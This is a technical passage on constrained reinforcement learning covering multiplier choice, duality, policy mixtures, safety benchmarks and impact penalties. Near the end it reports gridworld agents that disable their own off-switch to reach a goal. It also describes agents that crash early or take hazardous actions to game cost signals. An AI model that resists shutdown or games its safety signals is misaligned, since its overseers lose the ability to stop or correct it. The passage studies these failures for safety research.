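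The straight pieces make this λ easy to find. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) searches for it by intersecting lines. The paper minimises costs, so its graph is upside down compared with the robot's. For the robot, the search can start with λ = 0 and λ = 10. The straight route is best at 0, with a Lagrangian of 20 − 2λ, and the detour is best at 10, with 8 + 2λ. These lines cross at λ = 3, where solving the penalised problem gives the edge route, with a Lagrangian of 14 + λ. The edge route is under the hazard budget, so the answer is below 3. Its line crosses the straight route's at λ = 2. No other route does better there, so the search ends after four penalised problems.

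In a longer task, the agent can mix more generally, by averaging occupation measures, which record how often it takes each action in each situation. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so averaging two occupation measures also averages their returns and costs. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, by Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, describes the possible occupation measures of a finite, discounted problem as a convex shape with flat sides, whose corners are exactly the deterministic policies. Plotting only cost and return flattens this shape into a polygon, so the robot's picture applies to longer tasks too.

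*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) builds its proof on the same convexity. Let R*(d) be the best return within budget d, and take the best policies for two budgets. Some policy has the average of their occupation measures. It stays within the average of the two budgets and earns the average of the two returns, so R* at the average budget is at least the average of the two values of R*, which makes R* concave. A standard theorem then rules out a duality gap, provided rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly under the budget (Slater's condition). Altman's book had already established the result for constrained Markov decision processes.

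A neural network may be unable to represent the required policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can come within ε of any policy, the resulting error in the occupation measure is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This bound shrinks as networks become more flexible, but an agent that looks far ahead, with γ close to 1, needs a more accurate network to keep the error as small.

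In all these results, the budget applies to the average across trips. On one trip in three the robot still drives 4 metres among pedestrians, twice the budget. If the designer means that no trip should exceed 2 metres, the clipped corner is the right route and she needs a different cost signal. She could set the cost to 1 for each trip that exceeds 2 metres and 0 otherwise. The straight route would then score 20 − λ and the clipped corner 15, so the robot would take the clipped corner at any λ above 5.

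Even where an average is acceptable, random choices can be hard to justify. Csaba Szepesvári, a reinforcement learning researcher, observes in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that in applications such as autonomous driving they raise questions of accountability and reproducibility. But forbidding them makes the problem much harder to solve. He shows that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every large problem. His proof uses constraints that require the agent to return to its starting point after exactly as many steps as there are places on a map. A deterministic policy can do that only by visiting every place once, and finding such a tour is known to be hard.

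### One policy or a mixture of two

With a single budget, an optimal policy needs very little randomness. Beutler and Ross call a policy simple if it is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They consider the case where every simple policy with the highest return breaks the budget, while at least one other simple policy meets it with something to spare. They prove that either one simple policy or a mixture of two then achieves the best return within the budget, even when compared with policies that remember everything that has happened. In a note added in proof, they report the stronger result that some optimal policy randomises between two actions in at most one state and is deterministic in all the others.

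Their argument is that the cost starts above the budget d and can only fall as λ rises, so at some multiplier λ* it reaches d or jumps past it. If an optimal policy at λ* costs exactly d, it solves the constrained problem. If the cost jumps, approaching λ* from below leads to a simple policy that costs more than d, and approaching from above leads to one that costs less. For the robot with d = 2, these are the straight route and the edge. Both policies are optimal at λ*, and so is every mixture of them. Changing the mixing probability from 0 to 1 moves the cost continuously from one side of d to the other, so some mixture costs exactly d. Because that mixture is also optimal at λ*, Everett's theorem implies that no policy within the budget earns more.

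Beutler and Ross have the agent toss its biased coin again at every step. They warn in a footnote that, as a result, long-run frequencies don't mix in proportion to the coin's bias. They add that mixing two policies with equal scores can produce a lower score, unless both policies act optimally from every state.

In the bridge example, speeding along the road and crossing the bridge both score 1.5 at λ = 1.5. Suppose the agent mixes the speeding policy with one that crosses the bridge but would drive slowly if it were on the road. If it tosses one fair coin to choose a policy for the whole trip, it scores 1.5 on average. If it tosses a fair coin at the fork and another on the road, it crosses the bridge half the time, speeds a quarter of the time and drives slowly a quarter of the time. Driving slowly scores only 1, so the average drops to 1.375. The average stays at 1.5 if the bridge policy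 would also speed on the road, which is the better choice there at λ = 1.5.

For every policy that randomises at each step, Denardo and colleagues construct a lottery over deterministic policies, drawn once at the start, with the same occupation measure. The lottery's odds usually differ from the policy's odds at each step. Suppose an agent at a junction either waits or leaves for good, its discount factor is 0.9, and it tosses a fair coin at each step to decide. By their formula, the equivalent lottery has it leave at once with probability 10/11 and wait forever with probability 1/11. Both versions have the same expected return and cost, but with the lottery one agent in eleven never leaves, whereas the agent that tosses a coin at each step is almost certain to leave soon. The choice between them therefore matters to a designer who cares about the worst runs.

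Additional budgets require only slightly more randomness. Denardo and colleagues show that, with K budgets, an optimal policy can be a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies, which can be listed so that each differs from the next in exactly one state. Szepesvári cites a matching result from Altman's book that some optimal policy randomises in at most K states.

### Why the right multiplier is not enough

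Suppose the designer with a budget of 2 learns that λ* = 2 and trains the robot at that weight. The straight route, the edge and every mixture of the two all score 12, so a perfectly trained robot may end up with any cost from 1 to 4. Adjusting the weight doesn't help, since at λ = 1.99 the robot always drives straight and breaks the budget, and at λ = 2.01 it always takes the edge and leaves half the budget unused.

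The same λ* = 2 is optimal for every budget between 1 and 4, and the same routes tie each time. With a budget of exactly 1, every λ between 2 and 6 is optimal, and any value strictly inside that range avoids the tie and selects only the edge route. A multiplier can thus select a corner of the polygon but not a point between two corners.

The difficulty is most extreme in an example from Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*. A system starts in a safe state, where one action keeps it safe and earns nothing, while the other earns a reward of 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1 and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01. Massiani and colleagues reduce the problem to choosing θ, the probability of the failing action. Both the return and the risk equal 0.1θ, so the best choice within the limit is θ = 0.1. With a penalty p on failure, the agent instead maximises

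$$0.1\,\theta\,(1 - 0.1\,p)$$

The agent always fails if p is below 10, because the bracket is positive, and never fails if p is above 10, because the bracket is negative. At p = 10 the expression is zero for every θ, so every θ is optimal. This is the only penalty at which θ = 0.1 is optimal, but it also makes failing every time optimal, which is ten times the permitted risk.

Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk above zero. They show that a limit of exactly zero is different, because the agent then only has to stay among states from which it can avoid failure. Their conclusion is right about guarantees, but how much reward is lost in practice depends on how far apart the neighbouring corners are. A cautious designer can always raise λ slightly above λ* and accept the safer policy, which loses reward equal to λ* times the unused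 budget. For the robot that is 2 × 1 = 2, the difference between 16 and 14. In a problem with a million deterministic policies, the next corner below the budget may be so close that she loses almost nothing.

### Can one reward replace a constraint?

Maximising the combined reward R − λ*C can produce a policy that does not solve the constrained problem. Some deterministic policy always maximises a single reward, so this can happen when every deterministic policy is suboptimal in the constrained problem. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. Szepesvári calls it seriously flawed to argue from this hypothesis that a suitable reward, with R − λ*C the apparent candidate, should be able to replace a constraint.

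His example has two states, left and right. An agent on the left can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns +1 of reward but −1 on a second signal. An agent on the right stays there and earns +1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the second signal must average at least zero. Suppose the agent starts on the left 80% of the time. If it always stays there, it earns 0.2 on average. If it always moves, it earns 1, but the second signal averages −0.6, which breaks the constraint. The best policy stays on the left with probability 0.75 and earns 0.4, twice as much as the best deterministic policy that meets the constraint.

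This probability depends on how often the agent starts on each side. If it starts on the left only 60% of the time, it should stay with probability 1/3, since starting on the right more often allows more moves that lower the second signal. In an ordinary problem with one reward, some policy is best wherever the agent starts.

Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob picks each option a third of the time, all her strategies do equally well, but Bob could exploit any of them except that same even mix. In the constrained problem, the multiplier has Bob's role and is set to whatever value makes the Lagrangian lowest. With a budget of 2, the robot's straight route has a Lagrangian of 20 − 2λ, which falls without limit as λ grows. The edge has a Lagrangian of 14 + λ, which drops to 14 at λ = 0. Taking the straight route a third of the time and the edge two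 thirds of the time uses exactly the budget, so the Lagrangian of this mixture is 16 at every λ.

Szepesvári's argument is consistent with Paternain and colleagues' theorem that the best return within the budget equals the lowest upper limit that any λ provides. For the robot, both are 16. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent trained at λ* will get a return of 16 at a cost of 2. The two results can seem to conflict because Paternain and colleagues write that the constrained problem and its dual (the search for the best λ) are equivalent, and that weights and budgets trace the same set of best trade-offs.

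The same four researchers made this distinction two years later, in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They accept that there is no gap, but add that the optimal multipliers do not always lead to an optimal policy. In their example, an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to base. Flipping a fair coin for each choice solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. A deterministic policy cannot solve it, because in the long run it visits at most one of the regions. The optimal multipliers make time in either region worth exactly as much as time at the base, so every policy scores the same, even one that stays in a single region forever.

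An agent can still reach the right mixture if its designer does more than fix a weight. Schmalz and Trevizan's algorithm, CARL, finds λ* and then collects all the deterministic policies that are equally optimal there. Ordinary planning methods stop at the first optimal policy, so Schmalz and Trevizan had to change the stopping rule. CARL then solves for a mixture of these policies that meets the budgets. For the robot, this means solving 4q + (1 − q) = 2, which gives q = 1/3. CARL solved 1,264 of 1,290 benchmark problems, compared with 808 for the best earlier methods, but it needs a full model of how actions change the situation, which a learning agent usually lacks.

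*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* avoids that requirement by training one policy that takes the current λ as an input, and by continuing to adjust λ after training ends. Suppose the robot uses this method with a budget of 2. Each straight trip exceeds the budget by 2 and raises λ by two steps, while each edge trip stays 1 under it and lowers λ by one step. λ can stay near 2 only if the robot makes two edge trips for every straight one, which is the optimal mixture. Freezing λ at any moment would leave the robot on a single route. This is consistent with Szepesvári's claim that no single-reward problem with the same states and actions can replace the constrained one, because this method adds λ to the state.

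## The policy when the multiplier is zero

At λ = 0 the penalised objective R − λC is just the return R, so every policy with the highest return is optimal, however hazardous it is. For the delivery robot, the reckless route and the straight route both have a return of 20, so both are optimal, although the reckless route has a cost of 9 and the straight route a cost of 4. Choosing between them at random is also optimal, so an optimal policy can have any expected cost from 4 to 9. The route the robot learns depends on incidental details of training, such as which route it tried first.

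Any positive λ breaks this tie, because the straight route then outscores the reckless one by 5λ. The straight route is the best of all six at every λ between 0 and 2, so the robot keeps driving straight as λ falls towards zero. The reckless route is optimal only at λ = 0. The limit of the optimal policy as λ falls to zero is therefore the least hazardous of the policies that tie at λ = 0.

Beutler and Ross allow for such ties by letting the cost at a given λ have several values. They also prove that if λ approaches some value and the optimal policies approach a limit, the limiting policy is optimal at that value. Any limit as λ falls to zero therefore has the highest return. However, not every policy that is optimal at zero is such a limit. The reckless route is optimal at zero, but policies that are optimal at positive λ never approach it.

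### Return first, cost second

The limit is a lexicographic choice, which means choosing by one criterion and using another only to break ties. Here return comes first and cost second. (As λ grows without bound, the order reverses.)

To prove this for a finite problem, let R₀ be the highest return and C₀ the lowest cost among the policies that earn R₀. Let π₀ be a deterministic policy with both values. Its lead over another deterministic policy π is

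$$\big(R_0 - \lambda C_0\big) - \big(R(\pi) - \lambda C(\pi)\big) = \big(R_0 - R(\pi)\big) - \lambda\,\big(C_0 - C(\pi)\big)$$

If π also earns R₀, it costs at least C₀, so π₀ leads at every positive λ unless the two costs are equal. If π earns less and costs at least as much, π₀ leads at every λ. The only possible rivals are policies that earn less and cost less, and π₀ stays ahead of each of them as long as

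$$\lambda < \frac{R_0 - R(\pi)}{C_0 - C(\pi)}$$

There are finitely many of these ratios, all positive, so the smallest is positive. For any positive λ below the smallest ratio, every optimal deterministic policy has return R₀ and cost C₀. The same is true of optimal randomised policies, because a mixture is optimal only if every policy in it is optimal.

The smallest ratio is the first breakpoint. For the robot, the ratios are 2.5 for the clipped corner, 2 for the edge, 3 for the detour and 5 for staying parked, so the first breakpoint is λ = 2.

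Below the first breakpoint, raising λ never reduces the reward, but it may reduce the cost. For example, raising λ from 0 to 1 may cut the robot's cost from 9 to 4. If the robot was already driving straight, its cost and reward stay the same.

When an agent chooses from a continuous range of options, even a very small positive λ may reduce its return. In the earlier example, the agent chooses how much care e to take, with a return of −e² and a cost of 1 − e. At λ = 0.1 it chooses e = 0.05, which loses 0.0025 of return and avoids 0.05 of cost. Every positive λ loses this agent some return, but the return lost per unit of cost avoided shrinks to zero as λ does.

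The limit is still lexicographic in such problems if the set of policies is closed and bounded and return and cost vary continuously with the policy. The cost of a policy that is optimal at a positive λ can't exceed C₀, because π₀ would then be better. Its return is at least R₀ − λC₀, because costs are never negative. As λ shrinks to zero, its return therefore approaches R₀ while its cost stays at or below C₀.

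In practice, a tiny weight doesn't reliably break the tie. If training can leave the robot's score up to 0.5 below the best one, the robot may still take the reckless route at any λ up to 0.1, because the straight route scores at most 0.5 higher there. At λ = 1 it scores 5 higher. A weight well inside the range that doesn't reduce return is therefore safer than one close to zero. The designer rarely knows where that range ends, but a drop in return as she raises λ suggests that she has passed it.

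### Hazards that an unpenalised agent avoids

An agent trained at λ = 0 ignores the cost signal, but it is not dangerous in every task. If it is optimal, it takes a hazardous action only when that action brings at least as much return as any safe one. The robot drives straight instead of along the edge because doing so earns 6 more, and it may drive recklessly because that doesn't lower its return.

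Sometimes the damage itself lowers the return. Suppose pedestrians get in the robot's way, so that each metre among them delays the parcel enough to lose 3 units of reward. The returns of the reckless, straight, clipped, edge, detour and parked options become −7, 8, 9, 11, 8 and 0. These match the routes' earlier scores at λ = 3, so the robot now takes the edge even at λ = 0. The delay acts as a multiplier already in the reward, so adding a penalty of λ per metre would give a total weight of 3 + λ.

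This protection covers only harm that reduces the robot's own return. If the robot frightens pedestrians without slowing down, its return stays the same. Discounting also weakens the protection. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss that arrives 20 steps after the action counts for only about 12% of its undiscounted value.

In the simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues built, a robot at λ = 0 still has a reason to avoid some obstacles but not others. Pillars are solid and immovable, so a robot that drives into one stops making progress. The marked danger areas are circles on the ground that a robot can cross without slowing down, and only the cost signal records the crossing.

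### When zero is the correct multiplier

The optimal multiplier is zero whenever a policy with the highest return already meets the budget, a case that Beutler and Ross treat separately. This is one half of a general rule called complementary slackness:

$$\lambda^*\,(d - C^*) = 0$$

Here C* is the cost of the best policy within the budget d. The product is zero only if one of its factors is, so either the optimal multiplier is zero or that policy uses the whole budget.

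The rule holds whenever there is no duality gap. The maximum of the Lagrangian at λ* is then R*, the best return within the budget. The policy that earns R* has a Lagrangian of R* + λ*(d − C*), which can't exceed that maximum. Since λ*(d − C*) can't be negative, it must be zero.

With a budget of 2, λ* is 2 and the robot uses the whole budget, while with a budget of 5, λ* is zero and some of the budget is left over. The rule that the robot uses its whole budget when λ* is positive can fail if it has to stick to a single route. With a budget of 3, λ* is 2, but the best single route is the clipped corner, which leaves 1 unit unused.

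Even when the correct multiplier λ* is zero, training at zero may produce a policy that exceeds the budget. With a budget of 5, a robot trained at λ = 0 may take the reckless route, which has a cost of 9. Any λ strictly between 0 and 2 prevents this without reducing the return, so a small positive λ is the better choice for training.

The same tie can affect an adjusted multiplier. Suppose the robot has a budget of 5, the rule raises λ by 0.1 for each unit of cost over the budget and lowers it by 0.1 for each unit under, and the robot always takes the reckless route when the routes tie at λ = 0. One reckless round exceeds the budget by 4 and raises λ to 0.4. Four rounds on the other route, each 1 under the budget, bring λ back to zero, and the cycle repeats. The average cost is (9 + 4 × 4)/5 = 5, so the robot uses its whole budget, and a fifth of its rounds are reckless for no gain in reward.

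A designer can check whether she needs a penalty by training an agent without one, preferably in simulation, and measuring its cost. If the agent has the highest attainable return and stays within the budget, zero is the correct multiplier. If it exceeds the budget, she can't yet tell whether hazardous actions increase the return or the agent chose them over safer actions with the same return. Training again with a small positive multiplier helps to distinguish these cases. If safer actions give the same return, the cost falls and the return does not.

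### What agents did without a penalty

Safety benchmarks usually include an unpenalised agent. Most use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard training algorithm, and compare it with PPO-Lagrangian, the same algorithm with an adjusted multiplier.

In 2019, Ray and colleagues tested unpenalised PPO and PPO-Lagrangian on 18 tasks with a cost limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. Averaged over the tasks, PPO-Lagrangian earned 24% of unpenalised PPO's return and had 2.6% of its cost above the limit. The unpenalised agents scored well by taking unsafe actions. *HASARD* reports the same pattern for vision-based tasks, where unpenalised PPO set the upper bound on both reward and cost in every environment.

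Benchmarks like these can't show how often unpenalised agents are dangerous in general, because their designers want tasks where reward and safety conflict. Ray and colleagues included unpenalised agents partly to show that their tasks were not "trivially" safe.

The gap in return is also not a clean measure of how much return an agent must give up to be safe. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no return, and Ray and colleagues report that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn to walk safely. On the tasks with the simplest robot, an agent trained with Constrained Policy Optimization matched unpenalised PPO's return with about a third of its excess cost. This comparison can't show that an optimal agent could make the same reduction without losing return, because PPO was well short of the highest return. TRPO, another unpenalised algorithm, earned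 44% more than PPO on the same tasks.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested PPO on 26 single-robot tasks, and PPO exceeded the cost limit in all of them, by factors of 1.31 to 38.42. Five of the six largest factors came from tasks with a speed limit, where moving faster is hazardous but also increases the reward. Across the six speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 98% lower than PPO's, and its reward was 45% lower.

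*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) used a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a race car follows a walled track with 200 barriers. With a cost budget of 25, unpenalised PPO had an average cost of 291.49 and exceeded the budget in 74% of episodes. A penalised agent had an average cost of 25.14, just above the budget, but its return was 0.062, compared with 0.627 for PPO.

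The table compares unpenalised PPO with a penalised version on five of these tasks. It gives costs as multiples of the limit and the penalised agent's return as a fraction of the unpenalised agent's.

| Task | Source | PPO's cost | Penalised cost | Penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with a speed limit | Ji and colleagues | 38.42 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Four-legged robot circling inside a boundary | Ji and colleagues | 33.14 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
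| Car pressing buttons | Ji and colleagues | 16.09 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Race car among barriers | Tetteh and Fleming | 11.66 | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| Small robot pushing a box | Ji and colleagues | 2.31 | 1.33 | 0.98 |

The amount of return the agent loses by acting more safely varies greatly between tasks. The loss was smallest when pushing the box, where the penalised agent gave up 2% of the return and avoided 42% of the cost, although it stayed above the cost limit. On the button task, the penalised agent kept within the limit but got almost no return.

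The race car result needs more caution because it rests on only two or three training runs per method, and the penalised agent also received a bonus from a model that scored images of the track. None of the cars completed a single stage of the route, and Tetteh and Fleming attribute the lower costs largely to shorter distances travelled. On a version of the track without barriers, the unpenalised car had a cost of zero during training.

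Ji and colleagues' results also show that an unpenalised agent can fall far short of the best return. On the box-pushing task, the method of Tessler and colleagues earned 5.3 times the return of unpenalised PPO while keeping its cost at 0.94 of the limit. No penalised policy can earn more than a return maximiser, so PPO's excess cost on that task is weak evidence of what an optimal agent would do at λ = 0.

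Even in a safety benchmark, an agent trained with a multiplier of zero sometimes stays under the cost limit. *CRAX* tested eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25 and ten training runs for each method. Unpenalised PPO stayed under the limit in two tasks at the easiest level, one at the middle level and none at the hardest. In one of the two easiest-level tasks and in the middle-level task, it also earned the highest reward of any agent under the limit, so a penalty would not have helped. In the other easiest-level task, another agent under the limit earned more, which suggests that PPO had again missed the highest return.

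## The policy as the multiplier goes to infinity

At every λ above 6, the delivery robot takes the detour, which has a return of 8 and a cost of 0. Parking also has a cost of 0 but earns nothing, so the detour scores 8 more than parking however large λ becomes. This is again a lexicographic choice, now with cost first and return second. As λ grows, the agent ends up with a policy that has the highest return among the cost minimisers, which are the policies with the lowest attainable cost.

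### Cost first, return second

For a finite problem, let $C_{\min}$ be the lowest attainable cost and $R_\infty$ the highest return among the cost minimisers. Let $\pi_\infty$ be a deterministic policy with both values. Its lead over another deterministic policy π is

$$\lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - C_{\min}\big) - \big(R(\pi) - R_\infty\big)$$

If π is also a cost minimiser, the first term is zero and R(π) can't exceed $R_\infty$, so $\pi_\infty$ does at least as well as π for every λ. If π has a higher cost, the first term grows with λ while the second stays fixed, so $\pi_\infty$ does better than π from some finite λ onwards. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so a single λ is large enough for all of them. For the robot, this λ is 6, the last breakpoint.

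With a continuous range of options, the agent may only approach the limit. An optimal policy at λ scores at least as well as $\pi_\infty$, and rearranging that inequality gives

$$C_\lambda - C_{\min} \;\le\; \frac{R_\lambda - R_\infty}{\lambda} \;\le\; \frac{R_0 - R_\infty}{\lambda}$$

where $R_0$ is the highest return of any policy. The excess cost therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/λ. Under the same conditions as for the limit at zero, any limit of the optimal policies has cost $C_{\min}$.

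The left-hand side can't be negative, so $R_\lambda$ is never below $R_\infty$. A heavier penalty therefore can't lower an optimal agent's return below that of the best cost minimiser, which is the return in the limit. An optimal robot in this yard earns at least 8, however large λ is.

### Why this differs from ignoring reward

The rescaled objective (R − λC)/(1 + λ) has the same best policies as R − λC, and for each policy it tends to −C as λ grows. At any finite λ, however large, reward still decides between policies with equal cost. If the robot ignored reward and only minimised cost, the detour and parking would tie at 0, and so would every mixture of the two.

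On the rescaled objective, the detour scores 8/(1 + λ) higher than parking. This gap is 1 at λ = 7 and 0.008 at λ = 999, and it reaches zero only in the limit. The best policy therefore tends to the detour as λ grows, although both the detour and parking maximise the limiting objective. Parking is optimal only in that limit, just as the reckless route is optimal only at λ = 0.

A perfect optimiser would take the detour however small its lead over parking, but a trained robot might not. If training can leave the rescaled score up to 0.01 below the best, the robot may park at any λ of 799 or more. Using the undivided objective keeps the lead at 8, but then λ multiplies every error in the estimated cost. At λ = 1,000, overestimating the detour's cost by 0.01 lowers its score by 10, which is more than the lead, so the robot parks.

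Rounding can have the same effect. Suppose pedestrians brush past the robot wherever it is, which adds a cost of 1 to all six options. At λ = 1,000,000,000, the detour scores 8 − 1,000,000,000 and parking scores −1,000,000,000. Many programs use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are 64 apart at that size, so both scores round to the same value. A designer who wants the lexicographic policy does better with a λ only moderately above the last breakpoint. At λ = 10, the robot already takes the detour, and the detour's 8-point lead over parking is easy to detect.

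Experiments also show that reward has to stay in the objective. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on training agents with automatically checked penalties for their steps, compared runs with and without a reward for completing the task. With the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run, which the paper calls the "inaction trap". This outcome is possible in theory but not inevitable. If some policy completes the task without incurring any penalty, it scores the same as doing nothing, but nothing in the training signal favours it.

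Stooke and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in a four-legged robot that presses buttons. When they let the multiplier change very quickly, the cost weight u = λ/(1 + λ) swung between its extremes of 0 and 1, and the final return was lower. A steadier multiplier let the robot keep learning from reward in every round of training.

### Does an overwhelming penalty make the agent do nothing?

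Researchers often warn that a very large multiplier stops the agent from acting. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, write that too much conservatism "paralyzes the agent". They prove that above a finite weight, their agent always takes a designated baseline action, which they assume is harmless. Their proof requires every other action to have some penalty. The robot's detour has none, so no λ makes the robot park.

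The warning is correct if every useful action carries some risk. Suppose the detour crosses a cycle path and has a cost of 0.1 instead of 0. It then scores 8 − 0.1λ, and the robot parks once λ exceeds 80. If the cost were 0.001, the robot would park once λ exceeded 8,000. As λ goes to infinity, the robot gives up all 8 units of return to avoid any cost above zero, however small, because return affects the choice only between policies with exactly equal costs.

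Although hardly any useful action is perfectly safe, this case may not be the normal one, because an agent learns from measured costs and a small risk can easily measure as zero. If the detour injures someone on one trip in 10,000, 1,000 trial trips have about a 90% chance of including no injuries. A robot trained on those injury-free trips would keep taking the detour at any λ, so it would stay useful, but only because the trials missed the hazard.

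The warning does not apply if standing still is hazardous. Suppose a car on a motorway has lost its route. Stopping in its lane has an expected cost of 2, while driving on to the next exit has an expected cost of 0.5 but loses 3 units of return, because the exit is in the wrong direction. Stopping scores −2λ and driving on scores −3 − 0.5λ. The car stops when λ is below 2, and raising λ above 2 makes it drive on.

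Agents may also become safer partly by doing less, well before they stop acting altogether. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which harm a team that isn't present. A penalty on harmful favours cut the harm rate among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. The rate at which agents granted favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. The agents still granted about nine tenths as many favours as before, so reduced activity alone is unlikely to explain a fall of almost half in the harm rate.

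### Crashing early to save cost

A large λ can make the agent prefer an accident if the accident ends the episode. Suppose a car that drives on passes close to pedestrians, incurring a safety cost of 0.1 per step for 20 steps, and earns a reward of 10 for completing the trip. Crashing at once incurs a safety cost of 1, earns no reward and ends the episode. Without discounting, driving on scores 10 − 2λ and crashing scores −λ, so the agent prefers to crash when λ exceeds 10.

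| Policy | R | C | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 10 | 2 | **0** | −30 |
| Crash at once | 0 | 1 | −5 | **−20** |

The two policies tie when 10 − 2λ = −λ, at λ = 10. Above that, the optimal agent crashes. The recorded cost falls from 2 to 1, consistent with the monotonicity proof. The mistake is in the cost signal, which stops accumulating when the episode ends, so a crash has a lower recorded cost than a careful trip.

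Discounting can hide the problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, driving on has a discounted cost of about 0.88, compared with 1 for an immediate crash, so the car drives on at every λ. With a factor of 0.99, the discounted cost of driving on rises to about 1.82, and a large λ favours the crash again. *IncentRL* (2026) warns of a similar problem with a penalty that grows with the agent's distance from a target. The penalty includes a constant term, and an agent that incurs this term until the episode ends may do better by ending the episode early.

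The designer can fix this by continuing to count costs after a failure. If each of the 19 steps that the crash cuts off still costs 0.1, an immediate crash costs 1 + 1.9 = 2.9. A later crash also costs 2.9, because each of the other 19 steps costs 0.1 whether it comes before or after the crash. Driving on costs 2 and has the higher return, so it is better than crashing at every λ. The designer could instead make the crash itself cost more than the longest possible trip.

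### Impact penalties

In all these examples, somebody has already decided what counts as hazardous. Research on side effects deals with cases where nobody can list the hazards in advance. A common proposal is an impact penalty, which reduces the agent's reward according to how much the agent changes its surroundings compared with a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The weight on this penalty has the same role as λ.

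Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* why the weight on the side-effect penalty should be finite. One of their agents has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands in the shortest path. Another has to make an omelette. Breaking a vase and breaking eggs are both irreversible, but the first agent can walk round the vase, while the second can't avoid breaking eggs. The weight should be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the few seconds saved by walking through the vase, but small enough that it doesn't outweigh the value of the omelette. As the weight goes to infinity, the second agent leaves the eggs alone however much the omelette is worth.

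Their measure of impact, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, compared with the baseline. They tested it and several alternatives in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. For each penalty, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average score on a performance measure hidden from the agent. Their results therefore show how the agent behaves with a well-chosen weight, but not with one so large that the penalty dominates the reward. The hidden measure also counted the side effects, so a designer who can't list them couldn't tune the weight this way.

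Whether the agent does nothing when the penalty weight is large enough to dominate the reward depends on the baseline. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the person eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, even though the agent did not cause it. Agents penalised for relative reachability with this baseline took the sushi off the belt. Doing nothing is penalised here, so a larger weight strengthens the incentive to interfere.

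In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward of 50 for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. One version of relative reachability penalises only permanent losses of reachable states, and lifting the vase off the belt causes none. The agent can therefore rescue the vase at any weight on the impact penalty, just as the robot can take its free detour.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Doing nothing therefore has no penalty, even where it is dangerous. They give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A dominating weight on the penalty makes matters worse. Steering round the bend changes the outcome enormously compared with doing nothing, so the agent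 would incur a heavy penalty for steering and none for letting the car crash.

### Attainable utility at different weights

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. The agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the best total it could earn on auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s. It then maximises

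$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where R(s,a) is the immediate reward and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Dividing by the second sum makes the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

This formula gives an exact threshold for λ in the gridworlds where reaching a goal square earns 1 and ends the episode. The agent can't earn any auxiliary reward once the episode ends, so every $Q_i(s,a)$ is zero and the fraction equals 1. Reaching the goal is therefore worth 1 − λ, and at any λ above 1 the agent never finishes the task. The incentive is the reverse of the one in the crash example, where the cost signal ignored everything after the end of the episode. Here the agent is penalised for all the opportunities it loses by ending the episode. The threshold is 1 only because the goal is worth 1, since λ scales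 with the reward here too.

Turner and colleagues tested an agent on five gridworld tasks. In each, the agent should avoid a side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its own off-switch. One version learned by trial and error, and another planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the gridworld.

| λ | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| No penalty | An ordinary learning agent had the side effect in three of the five tasks |
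| Small | Side effects began to return in the crate task |
| 0.67 (default) | The planning agent had the best outcome in all five tasks, the learning agent in four |
| Above 1 | Agents never ended an episode by reaching the goal, and the learning agent left the off-switch alone |

In the off-switch task, the agent can reach the goal only by disabling the switch, so it does best to let the shutdown happen and leave the task unfinished. The learning agent did this only at λ above 1. It compared acting with not acting over a single step, which undercounts the effect of avoiding a shutdown that is still a step away. A dominating λ made up for this flaw in the penalty, but the same λ would have made the agent useless in the other goal tasks.

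### Lowering the weight until the agent acts

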